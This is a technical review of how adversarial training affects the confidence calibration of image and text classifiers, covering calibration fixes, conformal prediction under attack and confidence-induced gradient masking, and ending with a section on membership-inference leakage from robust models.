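Suppose a model makes 600 predictions at 55% confidence, of which 80% are correct, and 400 at 90% confidence, of which 95% are correct. Accuracy exceeds confidence by 25 points in the first group and 5 points in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17 points, all of it from underconfidence.

The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, therefore dropped the absolute value, so that positive values mean underconfidence and negative values mean overconfidence. This signed ECE is essentially overall accuracy minus average confidence, which in the example is 86% − 69% = +17 points. Opposite errors can cancel in the signed ECE. If only 52.5% of the example's predictions at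 90% confidence had been correct, the signed ECE would be zero and the ordinary ECE 30 points.

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores z by one number T, fitted on held-out data:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted labels or the accuracy. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so a best-fitting temperature below 1 is a sign of underconfidence.

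A single temperature can't correct every group of predictions. If the model in the example had only two classes, a temperature of 0.145 would raise the 55% predictions to the correct 80%, but it would also raise the 90% predictions to almost 100%. The ECE would fall from 17 points to 2, and the remaining error would be overconfidence. Other methods change the training or, as in conformal prediction, give a set of possible labels instead of one.

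### "Less overconfident" can still mean underconfident

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) uses different definitions. Its overconfidence score o is the average confidence on wrong predictions, and its underconfidence score u is the average of 1 minus the confidence on correct predictions.

In the example, 120 of the wrong predictions have 55% confidence and 20 have 90%, so the overconfidence score o is 60%, even though the model's signed ECE shows only underconfidence. A model that gave 86% confidence to every prediction and was right 86% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its overconfidence score would be 86%. The score therefore depends partly on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is a different property from calibration.

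The two approaches are linked by

$$o\cdot P(\text{wrong})-u\cdot P(\text{correct})=\text{average confidence}-\text{accuracy}$$

The right-hand side is the signed ECE with its sign reversed. In the example, u is 29.5%, and the left-hand side is 8.4 − 25.4 = −17 points. If a network's confidence drops on every image, its overconfidence score falls, whether or not its confidence was too high to begin with.

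### Clean CIFAR-10 images

Croce and colleagues measured the ECE of the l-infinity models in the RobustBench collection. It averaged 21%, compared with 4% for their one standard model. Most of the robust models were underconfident, with a best temperature below 1. The only overconfident models were the standard model and a robust model trained to maximise the distance to the decision boundary. Temperature scaling removed much but not all of the difference between standard and robust models.

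The highest ECE was 70%, for a model by Pang and colleagues. Adversarial training is probably not the main cause. Grabinski and colleagues also noticed unusually low confidence in a design by Pang's team, probably the same one, and it had low confidence after ordinary training too. This design normalises the network's features and final weights. Without this outlier, the average ECE for the collection would still be about 20%.

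Models trained against l2 attacks could be better calibrated than the standard model, but this advantage disappeared after temperature scaling.

Grabinski and colleagues took 71 robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from the RobustBench leaderboard and retrained each architecture without adversarial training. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the standard networks had high confidence in both their correct and incorrect predictions, while the robust ones generally had lower confidence in both. This is the best evidence that adversarial training itself lowers confidence. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the standard networks never had extra training data, even where their robust counterparts did.

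Their calibration figures are harder to accept. The average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.19 for the robust models, close to the RobustBench average, but 0.67 for the standard ones. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so an overconfident network with 95% accuracy can have an ECE of at most 0.05. To reach 0.67, a network that accurate would have to be severely underconfident, which contradicts the high confidence they observed.

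Grabinski and colleagues' general formula for the ECE raises each gap to a power p, averages the results and takes the pth root. For very large p, this gives the largest gap instead of the average gap, which could explain a value as high as 0.67. But then the robust figure would also be a largest gap, and its agreement with RobustBench would be a coincidence. The lower confidence of robust models seems well established, but these figures don't show that adversarial training improves calibration on clean images. Grabinski and colleagues note that robust models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

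### Why did an ImageNet study find both results?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models on nine properties, including calibration. It first reproduced the earlier improvement on a similar pool of three standard networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2) and their robust versions. The average ECE was 0.27 for the standard networks and 0.09 for the robust ones. Across 11 pairs that also included transformers and ConvNeXts, a newer kind of convolutional network, the average calibration error was 0.0056 for standard models and 0.0068 for robust ones.

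They attribute the reversal to the narrow pool in the earlier work. But the evidence for a reversal is weak. The p-value for the 11 pairs was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Across all 326 models, they found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error.

The figures for the three pairs are ordinary ECE, but those for the 11 pairs are the geometric mean of ECE and adaptive calibration error, which uses groups of equal size and covers the probabilities of all classes. The combined figures are so small because, with 1,000 classes, most of those probabilities are close to zero.

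The detailed results for the combined measure include the same three architectures, and two of them had lower calibration error with standard training. The error was 0.0021 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.0037 for the robust one, and 0.0023 for the standard WRN-50-2 and 0.0027 for the robust one. The choice of models therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The 0.27 figure is also surprising. The three standard networks have listed accuracies of 70%, 76% and 78%, so if all three were overconfident, their average ECE could not exceed their average error rate of about 0.25. At least one must have been underconfident in that test, unless the reproduction used different weights from the main study. Several sets of weights are published for these architectures, and a different training recipe can change a network's confidence considerably.

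The results probably still depend on which models are compared. For ConvNeXt-T, the combined error was almost the same after standard training (0.0077) as after adversarial training (0.0078), and both were well above the errors of the ResNet-50s. Newer architectures or their training recipes seem to affect calibration more than adversarial training does.

Training data also affect calibration. Hesse and colleagues found that training on the larger ImageNet-21k reduced calibration error from 0.0048 to 0.0026 in convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 in transformers. Both changes are bigger than the one they found for adversarial training, so a comparison could easily favour robust models if only they had extra data.

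| Comparison on clean images | Standard models | Robust models |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10, one standard model (ECE) | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Grabinski and colleagues, CIFAR-10, same architectures (reported as ECE) | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Hesse and colleagues, ImageNet, 3 pairs (ECE) | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Hesse and colleagues, ImageNet, 11 pairs (combined measure) | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

None of these errors has a sign, so the table can't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident.

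### Why would adversarial training lower confidence?

During adversarial training, a network is trained on attacked images, which it often misclassifies. The usual loss heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, so the network learns to make less confident predictions. Because clean images look almost the same as their attacked versions, much of this reduction in confidence also occurs on clean images, even though the network usually classifies them correctly.

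The robust network that Mądry's team trained on CIFAR-10 had 87% accuracy on clean test images and 46% under attack. If its average confidence were 65% on both (an invented figure), it would be 22 points underconfident on clean images and 19 points overconfident on attacked ones.

The explanation depends on the network misclassifying attacked *training* images. If the network trains long enough to fit nearly all of them, the loss would penalize high confidence less, so confidence should rise as robust overfitting begins. Measuring signed ECE throughout training would test this.

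Ledda and colleagues proved a theorem based on a similar idea for two classes, A and B. Let z be the true probability that an image x belongs to class A, and α the probability the model gives to A on the clean image. With unlimited data, ordinary training minimises its loss at α = z, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by β. For images of class A, the model's probability for A falls to α − β. For images of class B, its probability for B falls to 1 − α − β. The average loss is then

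$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

This moves every prediction towards 50%, except those already at 50%. If z is 90% and β is 10 points, the model gives class A a probability of only 82% on the clean image. It is right 90% of the time, so it is underconfident by 8 points. If β is 25 points, its confidence falls to 70%.

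The theorem uses entropy to measure uncertainty. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. At these optima, the robust model's entropy on a clean image is at least as high as the standard model's.

The proof assumes that training reaches a stable point at which the attacker can shift the probability by the same β in either direction. In a real network, β varies between images and depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. The formula also works only for β below one half, because a larger β would require the logarithm of a negative number.

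The assumption of unlimited data matters most for calibration because it makes the standard model perfectly calibrated, so any loss of confidence counts as underconfidence. Real standard networks are often overconfident, so a small loss of confidence could improve their calibration. This may be why some l2 models are better calibrated than standard ones, although nobody has tested this directly.

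Ledda and colleagues then measured signed ECE in 23 robust models from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. On clean images, 21 were underconfident, and the other two, one for each dataset, were overconfident by 1 point. On average, the models were underconfident by about 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet. Croce's team and Grabinski's team also used models from RobustBench, so the three analyses are not independent confirmations.

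The test supports the predicted direction but doesn't isolate the mechanism, because it included no standard models. Other parts of the training may also contribute. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images was underconfident by 9 points. The other 14 models, most of which used additional data or more elaborate methods, were underconfident by about 20 points on average. On ImageNet, the four ResNets averaged +6 points and the four newer networks averaged +17.

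### Confidence on attacked images

Grabinski and colleagues tested standard and robust CIFAR-10 networks with attacks that try to change the label. Under PGD, the standard networks were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones. The robust networks made fewer mistakes, and their confidence was more suitable. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, the robust networks' average confidence hardly changed, while the standard networks' varied widely.

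The robust models' reported ECE rose from 0.19 on clean images to 0.27 under PGD and 0.21 under Square Attack. The doubts about how the team calculated ECE apply here too. The team also points out that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. Standard models usually fall well below that under PGD.

An attacker may instead want to change the confidence. Raising it could lead a system to accept a doubtful prediction without human review, and lowering it could send reviewers many unnecessary cases. Ledda and colleagues simulated both attacks with 150 steps of PGD at the usual l-infinity radii. One pushed the probability of the predicted label towards 100%, and the other pushed all classes towards equal probability. The table gives the average signed ECE, calculated from their results for each model.

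| Average signed ECE (points) | Attack lowers confidence | Clean images | Attack raises confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 15 models | +28 | +19 | +9 |
| ImageNet, 8 models | +23 | +12 | −8 |

By raising confidence, the attack brought the signed ECE closer to zero for 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models. It raises confidence on wrong predictions as well as correct ones, so this doesn't make the models' confidence more useful. On ImageNet, all four ResNets became overconfident, by 12 to 28 points, while the four newer networks stayed slightly underconfident.

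For each image, the team also measured the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacks could produce. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and therefore a maximum possible entropy of about 2.3, the average difference was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the models. It was 0.15 for the fifteenth, but that model's design masks gradients, so a different attack might produce a larger difference.

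A model can have a narrow range without high robust accuracy. The model with a range of 0.34 had a robust accuracy of 52%, among the lowest in the group, while another model had 64% robust accuracy and the widest range, 0.92. The first model's confidence was hard to manipulate, but it was a poor guide to accuracy because the model was 39 points underconfident on clean images.

The theorem partly explains this resistance. A model that starts with high entropy needs a larger change to become very confident, and a model whose labels are hard to flip is harder to push to the decision boundary, where uncertainty between two classes is greatest. But high entropy leaves less room for an attacker to increase uncertainty, so a small range can result from low confidence alone.

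### Does low confidence flag unfamiliar images?

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has to choose one of its ten labels even for a photograph of a house number. Ideally, its confidence would be low, so that a system could reject the image. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence, so general underconfidence doesn't necessarily reduce it.

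Croce and colleagues tested how well CIFAR-10 models detect unfamiliar images, using clean images from CIFAR-100, SVHN and a collection of textures. Models trained with various l-infinity methods were worse at this than standard models, while models trained against l2 attacks were generally about as good. Extra training data could help standard models but gave no similar benefit to robust ones. One robust model outperformed the standard models because its training also targeted unfamiliar images.

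Ledda and colleagues tested six robust WideResNets on 8,000 familiar images and 800 unfamiliar ones, measuring uncertainty by entropy instead of the highest confidence. In one test, the unfamiliar images came from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10. In the other, they were handwritten digits from MNIST. The attack changed only the unfamiliar images, making the model more certain about them.

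| AUROC, range across six models | Clean | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| New classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.35–0.68 |
| MNIST digits | 0.60–0.94 | 0.54–0.91 |

Even without an attack, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images would also accept 51% to 70% of the images from new classes. Under attack, one model's AUROC on the new classes fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so it was usually more certain about an unfamiliar image than a familiar one. On the digits, its AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.91.

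Five of the six models detected the new classes better than the digits, although the digits look much less like the training images. Ledda and colleagues suggest that entropy mainly measures ambiguity between known classes. A new kind of vehicle may share features with both cars and trucks and so produce an uncertain prediction. A digit has little in common with any of the ten classes, but neither ordinary nor adversarial training requires the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes for such an image.

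## How can their confidence be made reliable?

Temperature scaling is the easiest way to correct a robust model's confidence, because it needs only some held-out images and no retraining. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) tries 500 temperatures between 0.05 and 2.71 on 2,000 images and keeps the best. Before scaling, its models had an ECE of between about 2% and 31.5%. The paper argues that this step is necessary before comparing the confidence of differently trained models.

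Temperature scaling closed only part of the ECE difference between robust and standard models in RobustBench, so Croce and colleagues suggested also building calibration into training.

Fitting the temperature on clean images can also make confidence on attacked images less reliable. In the earlier example, a robust network has 87% accuracy on clean images, 46% under attack and an invented average confidence of 65% on both. Fitting the temperature on clean images raises average confidence to about 87% on both, so the network goes from 19 points overconfident on attacked images to about 41. Fitting it on attacked images would leave the network about 41 points underconfident on clean ones. No single temperature can correct both groups, because the network gives them similar confidence but its accuracy on them is very different.

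Text classifiers have the same problem. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) used PGD adversarial training on a language model that labels film reviews. On clean reviews, its confidence was 98% and its accuracy 88%. On reviews altered by a word-level attack, its confidence was 87% and its accuracy 27%. A temperature that corrected the overconfidence on clean reviews would leave most of the overconfidence on attacked ones.

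Noise and blur can cause similar failures without an attacker. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), a temperature tuned on ImageNet worsened a ResNet's results on corrupted images, although it helped ensembles of more than three networks. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) chooses a separate temperature for each image, and this gave consistently lower calibration error than a single temperature as motion blur increased. Choosing temperatures this way might help with attacked images too, but an attacker could target the rule that chooses them.

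### Softer labels for easily attacked images

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that standard networks are most overconfident on the images that are easiest to attack. They ranked clean test images by the l2 change needed to alter the predicted label and split them into ten equal groups. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, but the expected calibration error was close to zero for the images that were hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, because networks were also fairly well calibrated on its most easily attacked images.

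Their method, AR-AdaLS, gives each group its own amount of label smoothing. It sorts the training images into ten groups in the same way, and every image starts with a target of 100% for its correct class. After each epoch, the program compares confidence with accuracy on the validation images in group r and updates that group's target:

$$p_r \leftarrow p_r-\alpha\,(\mathrm{conf}_r-\mathrm{acc}_r)$$

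If a group's confidence is 95%, its accuracy is 75% and α is 0.1, the target falls from 100% to 98%. It keeps falling until confidence and accuracy match.

With a WRN-28-10, AR-AdaLS reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.5% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.1% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.8% and 4.3% for temperature scaling. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the ECE of a ResNet-29 from 16.7% to 6.4%. Its advantage over temperature scaling depends partly on how the images are ranked. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, AR-AdaLS reached 13.2% when it updated the ranking by attacking the network throughout training. With a ranking computed once in advance, which took less computation, it reached 14.2%, about the same as temperature scaling (14.0%).

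AR-AdaLS trains only on clean images and isn't meant to make a network robust, so there is no robust accuracy to lose. It would also do little for a typical robust model, whose confidence is below its accuracy. The rule would raise the target in that case, but the target already starts at 100%, where the program caps it.

### Lowering confidence so that attacked images can be rejected

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, gave up on labelling attacked images correctly and tried to make them recognisable by their low confidence. In their method, CCAT, half of each batch is clean and half is adversarial. The target for an adversarial image mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

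$$\tilde y=\lambda\,y+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\Big)^{10}$$

For a perturbation δ at a tenth of the radius ε, λ is 0.35, so with ten classes the target probability for the correct class is 41%. Halfway to the radius, λ is only 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. The training attack searches for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest confidence. At test time, the system rejects every image whose confidence is below a threshold chosen to keep 99% of the correctly classified clean images.

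CCAT can preserve clean accuracy better than ordinary adversarial training. Suppose two clean images with different labels are exactly one radius apart, so each can be perturbed into the other. Ordinary adversarial training uses both labels as targets at the same point, so the network has to misclassify the rarer image. CCAT uses the correct label as the target for each clean image and an uncertain prediction as the target for the perturbed version of the other, so the network can still favor the correct label.

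The table gives errors on CIFAR-10. Every row except the first gives errors after rejection, measured only among images that the attacker can get past the threshold.

| Error (%) | Adversarial training | TRADES | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no rejection | 19.4 | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| l-infinity, radius 0.03 (used in training) | 59.9 | 43.5 | 68.4 |
| l-infinity, radius 0.06 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 92.4 |
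| l2, radius 2 | 98.3 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| l1 (sum of absolute changes), radius 24 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 58.8 |

CCAT nearly halved the clean error of adversarial training and was much more robust to l2 and l1 attacks, which it had not trained on. But its robust accuracy was 8.5 points lower against the attack it had trained on. TRADES was more robust to that attack than either method, though it used a network about ten times as large. On SVHN, CCAT had a lower robust error than adversarial training, 39.1% compared with 48.3%.

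Those robust errors may be underestimates. The best single attack on the SVHN model gave an error of 23.6%, but Stutz and colleagues reached 39.1% by combining the results of seven attacks with 84 restarts. For a network trained on half clean and half adversarial images, the best single attack gave 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%. Because the extra attacks found many new failures in the first model, further attacks would probably find more.

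Rejection is also useful only when a system has another way to handle rejected images. An attacker who only wants to stop a system from working could perturb images until it rejects them, and this measure would not count those rejections as errors. CCAT does little to improve calibration on clean images. Qin and colleagues measured its ECE at 2.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.5% for a standard network, and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.1%.

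### Training on images that lower confidence

CCAT lowers confidence, but most robust models are already underconfident on clean images. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this underconfidence. An inverse adversarial example is an image altered so that the network still labels it correctly, but with as little confidence as possible. For one photograph of a Samoyed dog, the alteration reduced confidence in the correct label from 40.1% to 2.3% without changing the network's prediction.

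The attack minimises the usual loss on the correct label plus λ times a loss that favours equal probabilities. The best probability for the correct class is then

$$\frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}$$

With ten classes and λ = 5, this is 25%, and every other class gets about 8%. Training on these images with their correct labels teaches the network to stay confident nearby.

Cheng and colleagues report that combining inverse and ordinary adversarial training gave the same robustness to PGD as ordinary adversarial training alone. At radii below 0.08, they also found the combination better calibrated on inverse adversarial examples. The preprint is unfinished. Two tables meant to compare the models are empty, and the formula for the calibration score has the opposite sign to its description. Robustness was also tested only against PGD, so the claim needs a test with AutoAttack.

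### Widening the margin

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tried to improve calibration through the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The robust margin, m_ε, is the smallest margin that an attacker can produce within radius ε. They proved that

$$\mathrm{ECE}\le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-m_\varepsilon}\big]$$

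If every image in a ten-class problem had a robust margin of 5, the ECE could be at most 9 × e⁻⁵, or about 6%. But an image that the attacker can get mislabelled has a margin of zero or less, so it contributes a term of at least 1 to the average. If more than a ninth of the images are like this, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative, since ECE can't be higher than that anyway. For a CIFAR-10 model with 50% robust accuracy, the bound is at least 450%. The theorem is therefore a reason to try widening margins, but the evidence that this works has to come from the experiments.

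The CalMO objective adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One is the TRADES penalty on differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images, and the other penalises margins that change quickly as the image changes. The table shows results for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights.

| Optimiser | Accuracy, ordinary loss (%) | Accuracy, CalMO (%) | ECE, ordinary loss (%) | ECE, CalMO (%) |
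|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2 | 80.1 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| AdamW | 80.7 | 83.2 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Muon | 80.3 | 81.7 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| SAM | 85.0 | 85.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The improvement with Muon is large, while the one with SAM is within the variation between runs. With AdamW, the TRADES penalty alone gave a lower ECE (3.9%) than both terms together.

These results don't show how to calibrate a robust model, because the baselines were trained without adversarial examples. Standard networks are often overconfident, and mild adversarial training would be expected to lower their confidence. The training here was mild, since three attack steps of 2/255 from the clean image can't reach the stated radius of 8/255. Morosini and colleagues compare clean accuracy and ECE, so the effect on robust accuracy is still unknown.

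### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the network's confidence is poorly calibrated. The split version computes a score for each of a set of labelled images held out from training, for example 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct label. With 1,000 images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 7%.

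The guarantee holds even for a badly underconfident network, because the threshold adjusts to whatever probabilities the network produces. But it is an average over all images, so coverage could be below 90% on cats and above 90% on cars. The guarantee also requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning they could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. An attack breaks this condition by lowering the probability of the correct label on test images only, so more than 10% of the correct labels can miss the threshold.

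Prediction sets can maintain coverage under attack if they are large enough, but then they may be useless. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that standard networks had good coverage under attack, but their sets included almost every class. On clean images, the same networks' sets averaged 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100.

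Adversarial training made the prediction sets much smaller. The table shows their average size under AutoAttack at 8/255. Coverage was between 91% and 96% in every case. Caltech256 and CUB200 are image datasets with roughly 256 and 200 classes.

| Average number of labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 2.5 | 14.3 | 23.7 | 17.8 |
| TRADES | 2.5 | 12.2 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
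| MART | 3.1 | 15.3 | 28.9 | 25.0 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that TRADES and MART often enlarge the sets even though they improve robust accuracy. Their results support this for MART, which had higher robust accuracy and larger sets than PGD training on all four datasets. But TRADES had slightly smaller sets than PGD training on three of the four.

Their uncertainty-reducing variant of adversarial training, AT-UR, penalises high entropy, which pushes the network towards more confident predictions, and weights each image by how highly the network ranks the correct label. They report that adding it to three adversarial training methods substantially reduced set sizes on all four datasets. Smaller sets don't imply better calibration, though. The entropy penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so it can also raise confidence in wrong answers, and robust models are often already overconfident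 on attacked images.

Another remedy is to attack the calibration images too. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, proved that, for small perturbations, coverage under a given test attack rises with the strength of the calibration attack. The usual guarantee applies again if the two strengths are equal. A defender rarely knows the test attack, so Qian and Xing asked which strengths keep coverage within a tolerance, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%.

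A stronger calibration attack moves this range of attack strengths upwards without widening it. This protects against stronger attacks, but coverage on clean images may rise above 93%, with larger prediction sets than necessary. The range is wider for networks whose probabilities change slowly as the input changes, which should favour robust models. Qian and Xing report that adversarial training produces smaller sets, which agrees with the comparison between standard and robust networks. Their experiments used a single-step attack, so the ranges could be narrower under a stronger one.

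Set sizes also depend on the attacker's aim. AutoAttack is designed to change the top label, but Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack to enlarge the set. It maximises a smooth approximation of the number of labels that score higher than the correct one, and it doesn't require the defender's coverage target. They report that it produced larger sets than existing attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, and that training against it made the sets smaller. The set sizes measured under AutoAttack are therefore probably not the worst case.

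### When extreme confidence looks like robustness

Extreme confidence can also mask a model's gradients and make the model look more robust than it is, as Croce and Hein showed with a CIFAR-10 model. Raina and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in an ordinary film-review classifier by using a very low temperature to push its confidence to almost 100%. Its accuracy under standard attacks rose as much as threefold.

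They found the same illusion in DDi-AT, a published adversarial training method, and traced it to a step that normalises the gradients during training. To correct for it, they fitted a temperature on clean validation text, attacked the rescaled model and tested the resulting examples on the original model.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
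| Ordinary model | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Same model, extreme confidence | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Same model, attacked after correction | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| DDi-AT | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| DDi-AT, attacked after correction | 31.8 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

Almost all of DDi-AT's apparent advantage disappeared. Gradient-free attacks can fail in the same way if they rely on changes in the predicted probabilities, so comparing them with gradient-based attacks may not reveal the problem.

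Very low confidence is harder to correct. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until the model gave each label a probability of almost exactly 50%, its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Fitting a temperature on clean text lowered accuracy only to 31.5%, while searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered it to 22.0%.

Most robust image models are far less extreme, and rescaling the scores does not affect one of AutoAttack's losses. The risk is greatest for methods that deliberately reshape confidence and whose developers test them only with PGD, as with inverse adversarial training. A model trained with such a method needs to be attacked again after its temperature is corrected, and if its confidence is very low, the attacker should try several temperatures.

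## Do adversarially trained models reveal which examples they were trained on?

Adversarially trained models often reveal more about which examples they were trained on than standard models do, particularly when training continues until the model withstands attacks on nearly all its training images. But some robust models reveal less than a standard model. How much a model reveals depends mainly on how much better it does on its training data than on new data.

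In a membership inference attack, the attacker only guesses whether an example was in the training set, whereas model inversion aims to recover the example itself. But membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training set knows that the person was a patient there.

### The simplest attack

The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model labels the example correctly. Suppose half the candidates are members. The attack is right about members that the model labels correctly and about non-members that it gets wrong, so its accuracy is

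$$\tfrac12 a_{\mathrm{train}}+\tfrac12\,(1-a_{\mathrm{test}})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(a_{\mathrm{train}}-a_{\mathrm{test}})$$

where the two terms on the right are the model's accuracy on training and test data. With no gap between them, the attack does no better than a coin toss.

An attacker can also perturb an image first and guess that it was in the training set if the model still classifies it correctly. This exploits the gap between training and test accuracy on perturbed images rather than clean ones. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) examined a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with 96% robust accuracy on training images and 47% on test images. The attack on perturbed images is therefore right 74.5% of the time. On clean images, the network's accuracy is almost 100% in training and 87% in testing, so the attack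 is right only about 56% of the time.

### Six defences and three datasets

Song and colleagues compared standard training with six defences. Three train on adversarial examples: PGD training, TRADES and distributional adversarial training, which penalises large perturbations instead of forbidding them. The other three, called verifiable defences, calculate an upper limit on the loss that any permitted perturbation could cause and train the network to lower that limit.

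Both attacks guess that an image was in the training set if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. The first measures confidence on the clean image, and the second measures it after perturbing the image with PGD. For each attack, the team chose the threshold that worked best against the model under attack, so the results are close to a worst case for this kind of attack.

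The table gives the accuracy of both attacks. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people under different lighting, and Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale images of clothing. The perturbation radius was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Attack accuracy (%), clean / perturbed images | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.9 / 54.3 | 57.1 / 51.0 | 57.4 / 50.9 |
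| PGD training | 61.7 / 68.8 | 58.3 / 64.5 | 74.9 / 75.7 |
| Distributional | 62.2 / 64.1 | 57.4 / 59.5 | 67.2 / 64.2 |
| TRADES | 58.1 / 65.6 | 57.0 / 58.8 | 61.2 / 67.1 |
| Verifiable, duality | 55.9 / 60.4 | 50.6 / 50.4 | – |
| Verifiable, abstract interpretation | 65.1 / 65.6 | 50.8 / 50.7 | – |
| Verifiable, interval bounds | 60.5 / 66.3 | 52.1 / 52.1 | – |

Perturbing an image usually makes it easier to tell whether a robust model was trained on it, because the model stays confident on most perturbed training images but loses confidence on many perturbed test images. Perturbation usually makes this harder with a standard model, which loses confidence on both.

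For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, using the model's confidence improves attack accuracy over the simple label attack by only one percentage point on perturbed images, but by 18 points on clean ones. The clean-image attack may be the greater practical threat because it needs only the model's outputs, while perturbing images with PGD requires the model's gradients.

A third attack used a verification method's lower bound on the network's confidence. On Yale Face, it reached 76.1% accuracy against the network trained with interval bounds, the highest figure for that dataset. Song and colleagues also tested PGD training on smartphone sensor readings from people walking, sitting or lying down. It raised the best attack's accuracy from 55.4% to 60.1%, so the effect isn't limited to images.

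They concluded that all six defences increase the risk. This holds on Yale Face, but on Fashion-MNIST the verifiable defences reduced attack accuracy to near chance, well below the 57.1% for standard training. The networks trained with these defences fitted their training images poorly, with clean training accuracy between 75% and 90%, so they performed similarly on training and test images and left the attacks little difference to exploit.

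To test this explanation, the team trained a small network on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which it could fit more easily. The best attack on the standard network was 71.5% accurate. With the duality-based defence, the best attack was 78.5% accurate at a radius of 0.75/255 and 72.7% accurate at 1.5/255, where the network fitted its training images less well.

### Why would robust training leak more?

The first of Song and colleagues' two explanations is the larger generalisation gap. They varied the share of CIFAR-10 training images that they perturbed during PGD training. The accuracy of the clean attack rose from 57.4% with no images perturbed to 67.2% with half, 71.1% with three quarters and 74.9% with all of them. Over the last three steps, robust accuracy rose much faster on the training images than on the test images.

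Networks trained with a larger perturbation radius also leaked more about their training data. The best attack was right 66.5% of the time for a network trained at 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. Wider networks leaked more too, since they could fit more of the perturbed training images.

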